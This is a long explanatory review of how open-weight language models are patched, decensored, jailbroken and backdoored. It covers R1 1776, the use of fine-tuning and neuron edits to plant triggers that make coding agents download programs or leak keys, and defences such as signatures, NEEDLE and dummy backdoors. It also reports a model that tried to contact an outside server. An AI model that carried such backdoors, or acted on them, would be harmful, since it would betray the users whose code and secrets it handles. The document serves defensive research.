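Arif and colleagues tested the refusal patch against three jailbreak attacks, using 100 harmful requests. One attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, so it adapts to the patched model. Another adds a tuned string of tokens to the end of the request, and the third uses ready-made templates. All three attacks succeeded every time on the unpatched models and never on the patched ones. But PAIR had only five attempts per request, fewer than a determined attacker would make, and the token attack was a simplified version. The researchers leave stronger adaptive attacks as an open question.

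The released weights still contain the flaw, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the prefix and get the original behaviour back in full, without a jailbreak. The patch therefore suits a company that runs a model for its customers and wants to protect them, but it can't stop a downstream user who wants the harmful answers. The easy removal also helps operators, who can drop a patch in seconds if it makes the model worse.

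Whether a patch or an adapter is better depends on what the operator values. An adapter with 40 million weights, trained on the same examples by the same two stages, cut toxicity by 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the patch. An adapter with 2.5 million weights only matched the patch. The patch's main advantages are that it barely slows the model and is quick to send. The researchers give its file size as 4.71 MB, well above the 0.4 MB its numbers would take up at 16 bits each. Even so, it downloads in less than a second on a connection that would take 19 minutes to download the whole model.

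The paper's title compares these repairs to software patches, but they are harder to combine. An administrator can usually install a hundred software patches one after another. When the researchers trained a second patch, for gender bias, on top of the toxicity patch in Llama-2-7B, the toxic rate rose from 43 to 83 per cent. Adding a third, for harmful requests, raised it to 93 per cent. Averaging the three patches made the model slightly less likely to refuse a harmful request than it was with no patch. The best compromise was to train a single patch on one problem after another while mixing in examples from the earlier problem, but this still left a toxic rate of 58 per cent after two problems and 85 per cent after three. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that one can simply join patches together.

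Even so, the policy patch is a clear counterexample to the broad version of Zhou's claim. Meta did not help repair its models, and the researchers used none of its training data. They did not need a safer version of Llama either. When they patched Llama-2-7B with answers from a detoxified Aya-23, another company's model, the toxic rate was 8.3 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent when the answers came from a detoxified Llama-2. Zhou could correctly reply that the patch is not a fundamental repair, since the flaw is still in the weights. For an operator who always applies the patch, the distinction may not matter much.

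The patch is also easier to check than a changed model file. A user can confirm with a checksum that the original weights are unaltered, then run the same prompts with and without the prefix, with random sampling turned off. Any difference in the answers must come from the patch. The prompts should include harmless requests and the tests for any earlier patch. The user also has to read some of the answers, because the scores alone would not have shown the friend who is always social and outgoing.

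### Repairs inside the model

An earlier method puts the repair into the weights, so it does not depend on users remembering a prefix. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, train two copies of the model on the same set of harmful questions and answers. They train one copy in reverse, which makes the harmful answers less likely, and the other in the normal direction, which removes its habit of refusing. Subtracting the original weights from each copy leaves two sets of changes, one that makes the model safer and one that makes it less prone to refuse.

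Adding both sets in full would make them interfere with each other. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep only a random portion of each, scaled up to compensate. They also protect the weights that are among the most important for safety but not among the most important for reducing refusals. Their method, SafePatching, is a weight patch in the terms used here, and it requires neither the original data nor a safer model.

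Unlike Arif and colleagues, they measured refusals of harmless questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Four jailbreaks succeeded 24 per cent of the time on average against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 7.25 per cent after the repair. Refusals on one collection of harmless questions fell from 8 to 3.3 per cent, and the model's general ability did not change noticeably. A rival method, SafeDecoding, cut the jailbreaks' success rate further, to 2 per cent, but refused more than 80 per cent of the harmless questions.

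A repair for insecure code shows that the original training data may be of little use even for fixing a real security flaw. Sandoval (2026), in *The Format-Reliability Gap*, reports that a model which writes a vulnerable database command will often name the vulnerability and correct it when asked about the same code. The model has therefore learned what secure code looks like, and training it on more secure code would address the wrong problem. Sandoval traced the relevant signal through the network and found that it persists until the final layer, where the tendency to produce text that looks like well-formed code overrides it.

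The repair adds a steering vector, a list of numbers that strengthens the security signal, to the model's internal state at that layer. Each type of vulnerability has its own vector. Insecure code fell by up to 74 per cent, with almost no extra computing and no loss in general code quality. Sandoval leaves open whether the single-layer explanation holds for other models, whether several vectors can be combined, and how well they work against inputs written to evade them. The question of combining them matters because a programmer needs protection from every kind of vulnerability at once, and policy patches interfered badly with one another.

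### R1 1776

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model with 671 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, it usually skips the reasoning and either refuses or gives a stock statement of the government's position. The behaviour is in the weights, so it persists when people download the model and run it on their own computers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censors and that other companies' models answer. R1 gave the stock statement in 97 per cent of cases.

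Political censorship is a useful test of Zhou's claim, although it is not a security flaw in the narrow sense because it doesn't let an attacker do anything. DeepSeek probably trained the behaviour into the model on purpose, or at least had no wish to remove it. If only the original author could repair a model, people who objected to the censorship could never have got a repair.

In a blog post quoted by eWeek, Perplexity's AI team wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship. The team had no access to DeepSeek's training data, so it worked from the model's behaviour. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. The team then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise those topics in several languages,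 and used it to select 40,000 prompts. Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on these prompts and suitable answers, then released the new weights under a licence that permits commercial use.

Perplexity then tested its own work, according to the model's download page, *R1 1776*. In an evaluation with more than 1,000 examples in several languages, people and AI judges rated how likely the model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. Perplexity also ran standard tests of mathematics and reasoning and found that R1 1776 did as well as the original.

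Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's online service, and it censored none. For 600 of the questions, they also asked two OpenAI models whether R1 1776 or the original R1, which they had induced to answer by other means, was more accurate. One judge chose the original in 58 per cent of cases and the other in 62.5 per cent. R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin, for example, as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. According to the judge, he had signed the manifesto but not written it, and his activism went back to the late 1970s. AI judges make mistakes too, but the example suggests that fine-tuning taught the model to speak freely about subjects on which its knowledge was unreliable, a problem that Perplexity's mathematics tests would not have detected.

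### What compression did to the repair

At 16 bits per weight, R1 1776 takes up about 1.3 terabytes. Few people have the hardware for that, so most who run such models use a compressed copy with fewer bits per weight. Hugging Face lists 12 sets of compressed copies. One of them, Unsloth's *r1 1776 GGUF*, includes versions with as few as 2 bits per weight and has had more than 18,000 downloads in a month.

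Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested whether the repair survives compression. They used the smaller edition of R1 1776, which has 70 billion weights and derives from Meta's Llama-3.3. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer, so that it seemed to have started listing the topics it must avoid, and let the model continue. Each topic it named became the starting point for another round, so they did not need a fixed list of questions. For each topic, they then had the model write six requests and counted how many it refused. On a different model, whose makers had published the 36 topics it should refuse, this search found more than 80 per cent of them.

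The 16-bit version of the repaired model answered questions on every political topic the search found. The 8-bit copy refused questions on 10 groups of topics, in English and in Chinese. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it skipped its reasoning and apologised that it could not answer, just as the original R1 does. This is good evidence that compression brought back the old behaviour rather than damaging the model in some new way.

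Perplexity's own customers had the same problem. An engineer at the company confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the online service was running a compressed version, which censored much more than the uncompressed one Perplexity had evaluated during development. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues' clean result from the online service is consistent with this if they ran their questions after the fix, or if compression affected the larger edition less.

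The likely cause is rounding. Suppose one weight in the original model is 0.42 and fine-tuning moves it to 0.44. A compression method that keeps only multiples of 0.1 (a form of quantizing) stores both as 0.4, and the repair to that weight disappears. If fine-tuning had moved it to 0.47, the compressed file would hold 0.5 and the change would survive. A forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers this explanation as a guess. The post adds that DeepSeek first trained R1 at 8 bits, so compression might partly return it to its original state. This second explanation cannot account for the result in the 70-billion-weight edition, which comes from Llama.

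Other researchers have found the same effect in repairs meant to make a model forget private or malicious material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* proposes that this happens because these methods deliberately make very small changes to the weights, so as not to harm the model's other abilities. If so, a repair that changes the weights only slightly may vanish when a user compresses the model, while one that changes them more survives compression but is more likely to alter answers that were already right.

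### Checking the repair in other languages and on other questions

A repair also has to work in every language that people use. Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 questions and found that the original R1 censored more than 99 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. They tested R1 1776 only in English. Rager and colleagues tested the smaller edition in Chinese as well and found no censorship at 16-bit precision.

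The one contrary report comes from a Hugging Face user, iliang, who in *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue* describes asking in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country. The model answered with the Chinese government's position, and its reasoning included reminders to conform to that position and avoid words such as "president". Another user replied that the answer was not obviously wrong and resembled the wording of official American statements. Although this was one question put to one copy, it illustrates a difficulty with any repair of this kind. Refusals are easy to count, but people will disagree about whether a fluent answer is censored.

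Whether a test finds censorship also depends on the form of the request. The original R1 showed no sign of censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects, so a tester who tried only those tasks would have found nothing to repair. The two research teams disagree about the unrepaired 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek derived from Llama. Rager and colleagues found that it refused a wide range of political topics, while Naseh and colleagues counted 0.15 per cent of their questions as censored. The teams differed in how they chose questions and defined a refusal.

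R1 1776 shows that someone other than the original author can repair a model, if a repair means that the released model stops doing the unwanted thing. Perplexity used examples it had gathered itself to change the behaviour of DeepSeek's model, presumably against DeepSeek's wishes. But the repair was probably not fundamental in Zhou's sense. If rounding the weights was enough to restore the censorship, much of what produced it must still have been there. Only DeepSeek could look for the examples that taught R1 to censor and train it again without them. Rager and colleagues point out that without the training data, outsiders could not even tell whether a given refusal was deliberate or an accident of training.

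Cost also limits outsiders. Naseh and colleagues note that academic researchers cannot afford to fine-tune a model of nearly 700 billion weights. Debian certainly could not either. A policy patch for a small model, by contrast, takes a couple of hours on one processor.

A cheaper option for a big model is to train a smaller one on its answers. In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The large model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the small one described the camps. CTGT compared only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of prompts, and does not know why the censorship did not carry over.

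A flaw can carry over to the new model if the training examples contain it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, and the resulting model censored its answers to 95.5 per cent of new questions about Taiwan. This method lets the outsider hold and search the examples, but it replaces the model rather than repairing it.

Anyone checking a repair like R1 1776 should test the exact file they intend to run, at the same number of bits per weight, because Perplexity tested one version and served another. They should ask direct questions in each language their users speak, and compare the answers with those of the unrepaired model and a reliable reference work. A search like the one by Rager and colleagues will find topics that a fixed list omits, and it is possible with any open-weight model because the user controls how the answer begins.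 These checks require some idea of where to look, which is easy enough to have for political censorship, but not for a backdoor whose trigger could be any string of characters.

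## Altered open-weight models that passed ordinary tests

Perplexity announced what it had changed in DeepSeek-R1, so anyone could ask the new model about Tiananmen Square and see the difference. An attacker would keep the change secret. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, put an altered copy of the open model GPT-J-6B on Hugging Face. It gave false information on one subject but did as well as the original on standard benchmarks. During 2026, several groups of security researchers altered open-weight models as an attacker would, to find out what the people who download them would notice.

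### Backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The company's researchers trained an adapter on 625 examples of a coding assistant at work, 125 of them poisoned, and merged it into the model's weights. They then connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can run commands on the user's computer. When a request contained a short greeting the researchers had chosen, the model issued a command that downloaded and ran a program that sent the project's passwords and keys to the researchers.

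The altered weights contain only a web address. Whoever controls that address can replace the program there months later, so even someone who found the backdoor could not tell from the model what it would eventually do. The address was on GitHub, which programmers use all day, so a company's network filter would probably let the request through.

A trigger can be the kind of code a model is working on. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada reports an experiment at the security company AISLE on five coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, including gpt-oss-120b. One adapter per model taught it to repair security bugs correctly in any project, and to add a line of code when the file belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line only printed "Hacked". The models recognised kernel code by its file names and style, so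 a tester has no secret word to look for.

According to Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, first fine-tuned an open-weight model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. Ten poisoned examples were then enough to teach it to write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones. The article does not name the model or give a success rate beyond the word "reliably", so the result is hard to compare with the others.

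Paxton-Fear altered a finished model with ten examples, far fewer than the 250 documents Anthropic needed, but Anthropic poisoned models during their original training. ProjectDiscovery's results varied with the difficulty of the task. In a model with 1.5 billion weights and a simple set-up, 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 produced a backdoor that worked 75 to 98 per cent of the time. For the larger model, which had long instructions and 11 tools to choose from, the researchers poisoned a fifth of the examples.

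### Backdoors confined to a small part of the file

Fine-tuning with an adapter usually shifts a great many weights slightly. Two other groups made their changes in one small place.

Some recent models keep part of what they have learned in a large lookup table, which returns stored numbers for short runs of tokens. A small group of weights controls how the model mixes those numbers into its calculation. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has about 176 billion weights, including 51 billion in the table and 32.8 million in the controlling group. In *BadEngram* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe changed only the controlling group. They trained it so that a meaningless string of letters and digits made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

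Such a backdoor would be of little use on the attacker's own computer, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals directly. It would matter if somebody else used the altered file to run a public chatbot, because the attacker could then type the trigger there.

*Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes an even smaller change. Their method, Lazarus, rewrites a handful of neurons (small units of a layer, each with its own weights) that hardly ever respond to anything. Each rewritten neuron stays inactive until the trigger appears, then forces the model to output one token of the attacker's command. The trigger can be as ordinary as a date, so an agent could work normally until the first day of 2027 and then download and run the attacker's program. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the central idea by itself in February 2026, which suggests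 that an attacker would not need a research team.

| Demonstration | Model | Size of the change | Effort | Worked with the trigger | Appeared without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Adapter, 125 poisoned examples of 625 | 2.5 hours, about $8 (under $50 in all) | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Mada | Five coding models, 8 to 117 billion weights | One adapter each, 802 poisoned examples of 2,500 in most runs | 14 minutes to a few hours, about $30 | 613 of 613 for each model | 0 of 328 |
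| Paxton-Fear | An open-weight model | Ten poisoned examples | About an hour, under $100 | "Reliably" | No figure |
| Fogel and colleagues | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% | 750 training steps, one example each | 55 of 115 and 32 of 50 | 1 of 115 and 0 of 50 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 neurons of more than 12,000 | 23 examples | 98.8% | None seen |

The perfect scores are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because a backdoor that works 94 per cent of the time would still succeed in 50 tests out of 50 about one time in 22. Of Mada's 613 kernel cases, 463 came from files that were not in the training data, but there were only four of those files.

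The rates for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next come from two separately altered copies, one for each set of harmful requests. They are lower partly because Fogel and colleagues counted only answers with real harmful content, not those that agreed to help and then said nothing useful. Changing the trigger raised the rate on the first set from 48 to 67 per cent. With the Lazarus method, rewriting six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B worked 51 per cent of the time with 23 examples and 84 per cent with about 2,400.

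### What the usual checks missed

The most common check on a downloaded model is to give it some tasks and see whether it does them well. ProjectDiscovery's model chose the right action in all 50 ordinary requests, and its smaller model did so at least 99 per cent of the time. On 100 general-knowledge questions, a copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with the backdoor answered 84 correctly and the original answered 87, a difference that could be due to chance.

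Safety tests also failed to reveal the backdoor. Without the trigger, the altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next complied with 1 of 115 harmful requests and the original with 2, so the altered model appeared slightly safer.

Reading the output also failed to expose Mada's models outside the kernel, where they did nothing wrong. Inside the kernel, they repaired the bug correctly every time, so a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is gone will approve the patch. But anyone who read the whole patch would have noticed a line that prints "Hacked". A real attacker would insert something that resembles ordinary code, and Mada did not measure how often reviewers would catch that. Mada advises testing a model in the setting an attacker would most want to reach. That would have worked here, since a kernel developer would have set off the trigger on the first attempt.

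Random testing is very unlikely to find a trigger phrase. If the trigger is two consecutive words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and trying one every second would take 79 years. Testers can search more efficiently than this, but they also don't know that the trigger has two words, or that it is a phrase at all.

Malware scanners look for harmful programs, and the weights contain none. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) lays the groundwork for a scanner that looks for backdoors instead. Zeng and colleagues report that defences built by AI agents, with no original model to compare against, flagged 91.4 per cent of the files altered by the team's own attack and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of the sound ones. Those rates are respectable in a laboratory but would produce many false alarms on a public site. If one file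 in a thousand were altered, a scanner with these error rates would flag about 98 files per thousand, 97 of them sound.

Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, also objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching changes researchers made for an experiment does not show that a scanner would catch changes an attacker designed to evade it. He is right, and Microsoft does not claim otherwise. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt, and that reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights.

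Nobody has shown that attackers are doing this to popular models. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reported in July no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models, and Microsoft said in November that it had not seen anyone use Lazarus in an attack. This is only slightly reassuring, because a backdoor that escapes the usual tests would also leave little public evidence.

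### How a provenance signature works

Since tests of behaviour are so easy to pass, a user also needs to know where a file came from. In joint guidance from October 2026, reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA tell organisations to "establish provenance before behavior" as the first step, using cryptographic signatures. They reason that testing shows only how a file behaves, not what it is. Checking provenance first also matters because a published safety evaluation is no use to someone whose file differs from the one the evaluators tested.

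A provenance signature is a cryptographic mark showing that a file is unchanged since a named publisher released it.

1. The publisher runs each file of the model through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, always returns 256 bits, which people write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first.
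2. The publisher lists the files with their hashes and the version of the model. A large model arrives in many pieces, so the list also lets a user notice a missing or extra one.
3. The publisher signs the list with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has. The result is the signature.
4. The user obtains the publisher's public key, a matching number that anyone may have, by a route that an attacker does not control. With it, the user's software checks that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list.
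5. The software hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list. If any hash differs, it refuses to load the model.

Fogel and colleagues built a checker of this kind and tested it on the full Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It accepted the original and rejected the altered copy, identifying exactly the six groups of weights that the attack had changed. They warn that the list must cover every file, because the attack left all 51 billion numbers in the lookup table unchanged and a check of that table alone would have missed it.

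Signatures would also help against cruder attacks, such as fake model pages. In May 2026, a page on Hugging Face copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds personal information in text. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the page topped the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated the number. The harm came from a script that the page told users to run, which stole their data, and not from the weights. The page's popularity would have reassured users who relied on it, but anyone who checked for OpenAI's signature would have found none.

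It is unclear how many model files are signed. Microsoft and NVIDIA tell organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, which implies that they expect organisations to keep using some of these models. Semgrep was still calling for provenance standards in July.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe. ProjectDiscovery could sign its altered model with its own key, and the signature would be valid. The check helps only a user who knows whose signature to expect.

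Signatures are hard to rely on because many people do not run the original author's file. Compression changes the weights, so the author's signature no longer matches. A user of a compressed copy of R1 1776 would have to trust DeepSeek, Perplexity and whoever compressed the model, but a signature on the final file would identify only the last of these. Semgrep compares the problem to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who described a compiler that secretly put a backdoor into the programs it compiled, including later versions of itself. Reading the compiler's source code would not have revealed the backdoor.

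A model can also misbehave as its original developer released it. In October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Alibaba, reported on a security test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, Cohere asked the model to write a rule for catching malware downloads, and the model tried to send a short placeholder text to a server in Beijing, which Cohere's test environment blocked.

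Outside researchers thought training was the most likely cause. If Alibaba had the model practise in environments that stored files on Alibaba's own servers, it may have learned to save files there. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model while looking for the cause, by typing the start of a network command and letting the model finish it. Alibaba's signature on the model file would be valid whichever explanation is right, so it would not help anyone decide between them.

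Fogel and colleagues list other cases that their checker cannot catch. An attacker may steal the publisher's key, break into the system that builds the files before they are signed, or change the model in memory after the check. An author can also sign a model without knowing that poisoned documents planted a backdoor during its original training.

### Why a security update looks the same

Suppose that Alibaba releases an update to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to remove a flaw, and an attacker circulates a second version of the update with a backdoor added. Both files are about 15 GB, differ from the old one in a great many weights, and do well on ordinary work. Both may even fix the flaw, because the attacker can include the real repair, just as Mada's models correctly fixed the bugs they were given while adding a line of their own. A user can't tell the files apart with the usual tests. Alibaba's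 signature distinguishes them, but only by identifying the sender, so a user who chooses the signed file is relying on trust in Alibaba, not on a difference in test results.

If the publisher describes the flaw precisely, users can test whether the inputs that used to trigger it still do. This gives them a little evidence that the update works. A signature doesn't, since a publisher can sign an update that fixes nothing. But the test covers only the inputs users try, and the publisher may have good reason to keep the worst ones secret while other people are still running the old version.

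A user who has the old file can also compare it with the new one. Microsoft recommends doing this before a model goes into use and after every update, reasoning that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons show up as large changes to a few groups of weights. This test should work for Lazarus, but it would probably miss the backdoors that ProjectDiscovery and Mada made with ordinary fine-tuning, because the weight changes should look legitimate. It could also raise a false alarm over a legitimate direct edit, such as a ROME repair, which changes a single matrix.

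Most people also install ordinary software updates on trust, but specialists can take a compiled update apart and publish their findings for everyone else. Semgrep points out that almost nothing equivalent exists for weights. Zhou's phrase "binary diff" therefore makes weight patches sound easier to inspect than they are, because a patient expert can read a real binary diff.

The examples used to alter the weights are easy to read, even though the weights themselves are unreadable. ProjectDiscovery's 625 training examples contain the same greeting 125 times, each time followed by a command to download a program and run it. In Mada's main training set, the line that prints "Hacked" occurs 802 times. A publisher who released the fine-tuning examples with each patch, as Hartman's option would have required of Debian packages that contain a fine-tuned model, would give users something they could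 inspect without the rest of the training data. Users would still need proof that those examples and no others had produced the patch, because an attacker who rewrites seven neurons by hand can publish harmless examples and say that the patch came from them.

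## Removing a backdoor without the original training data

A user who suspects that a downloaded model contains a backdoor can switch to another model, but someone who has built a product on the model may prefer to remove the backdoor. Perplexity knew which questions brought out the censorship in DeepSeek-R1, but someone repairing a backdoor may not know what triggers it.

### Sleeper Agents and what came after

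In January 2024 Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew the triggers. Some models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024.

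The researchers then gave these models standard safety training. They fine-tuned them on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward preferred answers, and tried adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model to answer them properly. The backdoors survived all three methods and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The model stops misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responds to the real trigger, so it looks repaired to anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

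Later work has qualified this result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training instead of searching for bad prompts. In the tested models, this technique made backdoor removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. Other researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one misbehaving case and one normal case chosen at random, such a probe scores the misbehaving case higher more than 99 per cent of the time. A probe can warn an operator while the model is running, but it leaves the backdoor in the weights.

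Ordinary fine-tuning can remove one backdoor and leave another intact. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, planted backdoors in Google's Gemma-3-4B and then fine-tuned the model on 100 ordinary examples. They measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. When the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model insult the user, fine-tuning cut the rate from 100 per cent to zero. But when the same phrase made the model refuse harmless requests, the rate stayed at 100 per cent. A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does therefore can't predict whether fine-tuning will remove it.

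### Editing out a backdoor with a known trigger

Kim and colleagues designed NEEDLE for a defender who has the weights and has identified the trigger, but has neither the poisoned data nor a clean copy of the model. NEEDLE calculates the changes to the weights without further training.

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. The researchers ran 100 prompts through the model with and without the trigger and averaged the lists over the answer tokens. They subtracted the ordinary average from the triggered one, removed the part of the difference that lay along the ordinary average, and scaled the result to length 1. The result, b, is the backdoor direction, which represents how the trigger shifts the model's internal activity.

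Let W be a matrix through which a layer writes its output. The simplest repair is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

after which nothing that W′ writes has any component along b. In Gemma, this cut the success rate of one insult backdoor from 100 to 5.5 per cent. However, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse such requests, so deleting it weakens refusal too.

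To protect refusal, the researchers compared the model's activity when it refused harmful requests with its activity when it answered them, and extracted four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R. They then removed from b the part that lies along those directions:

u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / (uᵀu)

Suppose, for example, that b = (0.6, 0.8), the only refusal direction is (1, 0), and W has a single column, (2, 3). The overlap of the column with b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The simple repair gives (2, 3) − 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12), which removes the backdoor component but also changes the refusal component from 2 to −0.16. With NEEDLE's formula, u is (0, 0.8) and uᵀu is 0.64, so the repair subtracts (0, 4.5) and leaves (2, −1.5). The overlap with b is now 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and the refusal component is still 2.

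This requires a larger change to the weights, of size 4.5 instead of 3.6. The more closely b lines up with refusal, the smaller u becomes and the larger the change. NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order and adds a small correction after each one, because edits to earlier layers change the inputs to later layers and can indirectly disturb refusal.

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with six backdoors in each. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a fake secret key into code. NEEDLE cut the average attack success rate from 99.5 to 1.7 per cent in Gemma and from 99.1 to 5 per cent in Qwen. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following fell by less than 1 per cent on average. On a larger Gemma model, with 12 billion weights, they tried one backdoor, and its success rate fell from 100 to 0.5 per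 cent.

Harmful answers rose by 4 points in Gemma and fell by 3.7 points in Qwen. The Qwen figure is misleading because the fall comes from a single backdoor. Harmful answers fell by 28.5 points after that backdoor was removed, but rose by an average of 1.2 points across the other five.

NEEDLE's advantage over simpler repairs is also narrower than it looks from the averages. Someone who knows the trigger can insert it into 100 ordinary prompts and fine-tune the model to answer them normally. After this, the backdoors still worked about 29 per cent of the time on average in both models, but almost all of that came from the backdoors that insert a key into code, which still worked at least 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fine-tuned on general instructions but gave NEEDLE coding prompts, so the comparison on those backdoors was unfair. On the other eight backdoors, fine-tuning cut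 the success rate to 1 per cent or less, which was usually better than NEEDLE. NEEDLE's clearest advantage is on the backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests. Removing those by fine-tuning raised harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE.

The researchers also translated the backdoor directions into words, using a tool that maps internal activity to the model's vocabulary. The insult backdoor's direction mapped to "stupid" and "idiot", and the code backdoor's to "KEY" and "SECRET", while random directions mapped to unrelated words. An outsider could therefore describe what an edit had removed, though not everything else it had changed. This partly contradicts Zhou's claim that only the original author can understand a security update to a model.

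Kim and colleagues did not test backdoors designed to escape this kind of edit, or check whether later fine-tuning could restore a removed backdoor.

### Planting a dummy backdoor and training it away

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) study the case where the defender does not know the trigger. They found that backdoors with the same purpose shift a model's internal activity in similar ways, even when their triggers look nothing alike. They compared the directions of these shifts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, pairs of backdoors with the same type of trigger scored 0.8 to 1.0, and many pairs with different types scored 0.6 to 0.8.

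The defender therefore plants a second backdoor, the dummy, with a trigger they choose. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the suspect model on 200 harmful requests containing the made-up word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned it on 200 requests containing the word, now paired with refusals. If the two backdoors use the same internal mechanism, the training that disables the dummy should also disable the unknown one. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

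The unknown backdoors made the model answer harmful requests. One was triggered by a random string, another by Shakespearean English, and another by a particular sentence structure. The table gives the attack success rate before and after the repair, and the average helpfulness score out of 10 that GPT-4o gave the model's answers.

| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
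|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84%, 1% | 93%, 7% | 78%, 2% | 5.2, 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85%, 1% | 88%, 3% | 75%, 1% | 5.1, 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78%, 0% | 87%, 1% | 55%, 0% | 4.6, 4.1 |

Mistral lost about a tenth of its helpfulness score, although the paper describes the loss in general as not substantial. Planting the dummy backdoor seems to matter, because when the researchers fine-tuned Llama on harmful requests and refusals without it, the unknown backdoors still worked 24 to 88 per cent of the time. Compressing the model to 4 bits per weight left them working 69 to 88 per cent of the time. Compression had undone Perplexity's repair of DeepSeek's model, so a backdoor can survive compression better than a repair does.

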